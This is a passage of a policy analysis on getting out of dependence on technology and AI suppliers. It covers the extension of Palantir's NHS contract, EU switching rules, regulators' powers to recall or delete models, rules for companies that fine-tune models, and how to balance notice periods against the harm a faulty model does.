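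NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it did not want an extension. At a June hearing recorded in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ayub Bhayat, the official in charge of the platform, said that the original procurement had taken over 15 months. At that speed, the NHS would have had to start looking for a new supplier by December 2025, a year before the notice deadline, just to choose one by March 2027.

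Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, told the same hearing that ending such a contract takes one to three years, usually with procurement and transition running at the same time. Bhayat said that changes in procurement law might allow a quicker process. When asked whether a new supplier could be in place by March, he said he did not have an answer.

Two parliamentary committees wanted the government to leave Palantir anyway. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged it to build a replacement in-house or find a British supplier (*MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). The health committee made a similar recommendation in July. According to Computer Weekly, it also asked what advice ministers had received on getting a new contractor in place by March.

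James Frith, the health minister responsible, replied in a letter dated 21 August (Parliament, *Correspondence from Minister Frith*, 2026). He denied that the NHS was locked in but warned that normal procurement timetables made a successor by March unlikely, according to The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*. Wired-Gov's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that in October the government agreed to develop a strategy against supplier lock-in, but neither promised to leave Palantir nor ruled it out.

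On 16 November Frith told MPs that the contract would run until March 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) quotes him calling the two extra years "a bridge, not the destination".

Campaigners disputed that the NHS had needed a replacement by March 2027. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, pointed to a schedule in the contract that requires Palantir to keep supporting the service for up to 24 months after termination. Hegarty works for Foxglove, a group that campaigns against the contract. Smyth (2025), in the ministerial answer *NHS*, confirmed that the contract obliges Palantir to help find a successor, carry out the transition and move data, but did not mention the 24-month period.

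If Hegarty is right, the government could have given notice in December and used the next two years, the same length as the extension, to buy and install a replacement. Giving notice would have committed it to leaving. Under the extension, hospitals probably get a more normal service, but they also have two more years to build on the platform.

The new timetable may also be too short. The government plans to begin procurement in the second half of 2027 and expects it to take 18 months, so it would finish between January and June 2029. Even with the earliest start, a new supplier would have about three months to install its system before the contract ends. Unless the 18 months include installation, the NHS will probably need Palantir's termination support or another extension. *WIN* (2026), by Good Law Project, which also campaigned against the contract, dates the start of the transition to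 January 2027. Hospitals could use the months between then and the start of procurement to prepare their data and try alternatives.

People also disagree about how much the NHS could take with it if it left the platform. According to Frith's letter, the NHS holds the rights to its data models and to anything built on the platform, so it could move both to another system. At the June hearing, Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for NHS Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault, where a customer who changes banks takes their belongings but leaves behind some of the tools they used to make them. He thought organisations that had few digital systems before the platform arrived were most at risk of lock-in. Organisations that had assembled their own systems from separate components could replace one component at a time.

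The difficulty of leaving also depends on how much people use the platform. NHS England counted 139 hospital trusts as "live" in June, but 52 of them used none of the platform's applications, according to a London Review of Books report cited in The Week's *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*. Those 52 presumably have little to replace. For the others, Thompson warned that the NHS would have to stop developing the platform while a new one caught up, delaying further benefits. The size of that loss is uncertain because the official statistics regulator found that NHS England lacked sufficient evidence that the platform had improved performance.

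Powell reports that Palantir and NHS England both say the platform has safeguards against lock-in and is improving services. Palantir welcomed the extension, and Tom Watson, a senior vice president at the company, said in a statement quoted in The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* that it was proud of helping to deliver more operations and speed up discharges.

Palantir also cites a customer's departure as proof that there was no lock-in. In March 2022 its software for Homes for Ukraine, a British scheme to house refugees, was running within nine days. The government had replaced it with its own system by September 2025, three and a half years later. Tech Trenches, which tells the story, adds that the government had renewed the contract because leaving looked riskier than staying.

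### Laws that make leaving easier

Two EU laws require some of this preparation. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Data Act, whose switching rules have applied since September 2025, covers cloud suppliers and their customers in any industry. Neither applies to the NHS, since the UK has left the EU.

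| | DORA | Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The financial firm | The cloud supplier |
| AI services covered | Hosted services, with exit strategies required for those that support a critical or important function | Hosted services that fit the Act's definition of a data processing service, with exemptions for test versions and some custom-built services |
| Main requirement | A documented exit plan that the firm has tested, and a transition period in the contract | Limits on notice and switching time, export of the customer's data, and an end to switching charges |
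| Not covered | A model the firm downloads and runs on its own computers | The same |

Under DORA, the insurer must decide whether losing its letter-sorting model would seriously disrupt its business. If so, it must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work and data without interrupting service to its clients. It must also keep a register of its contracts for such services and, before signing a new one, consider whether it is relying too heavily on a supplier that would be hard to replace. DORA therefore makes the inventory and the rehearsed exit legal duties rather than just good practice, at least for important work. A firm could still satisfy an inspector with a long exit plan that would fail in practice, the kind of proxy compliance that Burnat and Davidson describe.

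The Data Act limits what a supplier can do to keep a customer who wants to leave. The supplier can require no more than two months' notice, and must then normally complete the switch within 30 days. If that is technically infeasible, it must explain why and can take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027 it can no longer charge for switching.

The Act does not mention AI models. A hosted model sold as a cloud service on shared computers probably fits its definition, but some services will be harder to classify. The customer has a right to data generated by its use of the service, which should include its stored prompts and the answers it received. The supplier can keep its trade secrets and intellectual property, so it does not have to hand over a model's weights. A customer that paid to fine-tune a model may find it hard to argue that the result is its data.

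Even if a supplier met every deadline in these switching rules and charged nothing, the insurer would still have to rewrite its prompt, repeat its tests and retrain its staff to adapt to a different model. The rules help a customer who has decided to leave, but they do not set a minimum notice period for a supplier that decides to retire a model.

### Powers to order a correction

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by requesting that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which may offer commitments instead. A provider that does not comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market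 before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules. For now, the rules are therefore weakest for these older models, which dependents have had the most time to build on.

A provider can carry out such a request for a hosted model by cutting off access in the EU, but for an open-weight model it can only delete its own page, ask other sites to remove their copies and tell users to stop using the model. The Commission's power over models applies to providers, while national authorities can separately order companies that use AI systems that present a risk to take corrective action. They would first have to find those companies, which is difficult if a copy runs on private computers.

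In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models built with data obtained through unfair or deceptive practices. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was already on, and they could not turn it off until April 2019. The company also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, although it had promised to delete them.

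Everalbum developed face recognition software using millions of images of faces from users' photographs, combined with images from public datasets. It sold this technology to other businesses under the name Paravision. In its final order, in May 2021, the FTC gave the company 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed wholly or partly with the users' images. The company also had to delete the photographs from closed accounts and the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without users' consent.

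Deleting the whole model avoided the problem of removing particular photographs from its weights. It also made the company give up what it had gained from the data, which deleting only the photographs would not have done. Paravision said at the time that it had released a new model in September 2020 that used no data from Ever. The company could therefore keep selling face recognition, which suggests that a supplier with other data can sometimes survive such an order without much disruption to its customers.

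Only Everalbum had a duty to delete. A business that had installed the software on its own servers was not a party to the case, and a copy of the weights posted online would have been even harder to reach. An order could require the company to notify its customers and to replace the software where contracts allow it. For copies held by strangers, the FTC would need a separate legal case against each holder it could identify. The FTC also needs a breach of the law to act, so it could not order the deletion of a lawfully built model just because it had become unreliable.

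### Companies that modify models

A correction by the original developer may not reach people who use a derivative. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines what the law should require of those who fine-tune or otherwise change somebody else's model. Many developers do this. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 customer organisations during 2023.

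Such developers can weaken a model's safeguards deliberately or by accident. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data made models less safe. They also cite research on cheap ways to improve a finished model, most of which raised its test scores more than using five times the training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

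Modifying a model can take so little compute that it is hard to write a rule based on compute. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B. A company that used 1% of the original compute would be far below that threshold, even if it had removed the model's safeguards.

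Williams and colleagues compare three options for governments: regulate the companies that modify models, make the original developers reduce the risk, or rely on existing liability law and voluntary guidance. Regulating thousands of varied companies would be difficult and might discourage useful work. The original developers are fewer and usually richer, and they can restrict modifications made through their own services. However, they cannot foresee every change or control what happens to downloaded weights. Williams and colleagues expect that rules for original developers will be necessary, and would add direct rules for companies that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

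They found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modification had caused concrete harm, partly because harm is hard to trace to a particular change. Thorn's evidence on modified image models and child abuse images is a serious exception.

Regulators could also help corrections reach products built on a released model. They might require a company that sells a fine-tuned model for medical use to record which base model it started from, keep its training examples, and rebuild its version within a set time after the base model's developer repairs a serious fault. A company that had planned for this could do it fairly easily. The rule would mostly help with accidental faults in commercial products, because hobbyists could not be expected to comply and people who deliberately remove safeguards would ignore it.

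### Suppliers on whom a whole sector relies

Each bank's exit plan might be sensible on its own but fail if all the banks had to leave the same supplier in the same week. If 40 banks name the same backup supplier, and it has spare capacity for ten, 30 of the plans will not work. A bank cannot discover this from its own records, so someone has to look at the whole sector.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other financial regulators then supervise the services it provides to financial firms, under rules that took effect in January 2025. The supplier must map what those services depend on, test whether it can cope with severe disruption, report incidents, and have arrangements for ending a service in an orderly way. The regulators can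 demand information, give directions and, in serious cases, limit the supplier's business with financial firms.

The regime has been slow to start. When the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported in January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The committee wanted it to designate major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026.

The EU has gone further under DORA. In November 2025 its financial supervisors named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Since many banks use AI models through those clouds, the supervisors can examine the hosting even where they do not directly oversee the model's developer. If a supplier ignores their recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend use of its service or end their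 contracts with it.

Both regimes focus mainly on whether a service keeps running. A model that is always available but wrongly rejects loan applications might pass most of their checks. Supervisors would have to ask whether the supplier could repair or replace it quickly, and whether the banks could manage without it in the meantime. Supervision might also make a large supplier look safer than its rivals and so bring it more customers. To help prevent this, the UK rules forbid designated suppliers from implying that the regulators have endorsed them.

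### Easy withdrawal and dependable supply

The people harmed by a faulty model want it withdrawn quickly, while customers want to be sure that a model will still be available next month. The best notice period depends on the harm to both groups. Suppose shutting down a model without warning does 60 units of harm to its customers, and each month of notice reduces this by 10. If the fault does 5 units of harm a month, each month of notice up to the sixth prevents more harm than it allows, so six months is best. If the fault does 20 units a month, the supplier should shut the model down at once.

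No single notice period suits both faults, which is why many policies combine a long period with an exception for emergencies:

| Arrangement | Whom it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, such as OpenAI's six months for most models | Customers with a lot to rebuild | The fault continues to do harm |
| Emergency exception, such as the 90-day minimum for some security faults in the Model Context Protocol | People whom the fault endangers | Someone has to decide what counts as an emergency |
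| Compensation, such as refunds or credits | Customers who lose the service | Whoever pays may resist a withdrawal, and customers may prepare less |

An exception is open to abuse if the supplier or government that uses it never has to justify doing so. A supplier could call a model unsafe to get rid of customers it no longer wants to serve. One safeguard would be to allow an immediate shutdown but require evidence soon afterwards. For instance, a government order might lapse after 14 days unless an independent body had reviewed the technical evidence and agreed to extend it. That would protect people during the first two weeks and give customers some assurance that a model would not stay offline for long without good evidence. Customers might then be less likely to move to local copies, as some had reason to do after the suspension of Fable 5.

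How compensation is calculated affects whether customers prepare. Suppose a sudden withdrawal costs a prepared customer 10 and an unprepared one 60, preparation costs 8 a year, and the chance of a withdrawal is 20% a year. Preparation then saves an average of 10 a year, which is more than it costs. If someone else paid every customer's full loss, nobody would have a financial reason to prepare. A flat payment of 10 would preserve that reason, because it would cover a prepared customer's whole loss but leave an unprepared customer with a loss of 50.

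But flat payments would be harsh on a small clinic that could not afford to prepare, and a public authority might do better to pay for the clinic's exit plan in advance. A supplier that has to fund the payments also has a reason to play down faults. The shared insurance that O'Brien and colleagues suggested could reduce that incentive if it charged higher premiums to suppliers that hide faults or whose customers have no tested way to leave.

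These arrangements are of little use for a free artefact such as the stroke table, because its users have no contract with the person who uploaded it. A research funder could still pay someone to repeat an affected study with better data, which would give people relying on the original a replacement.
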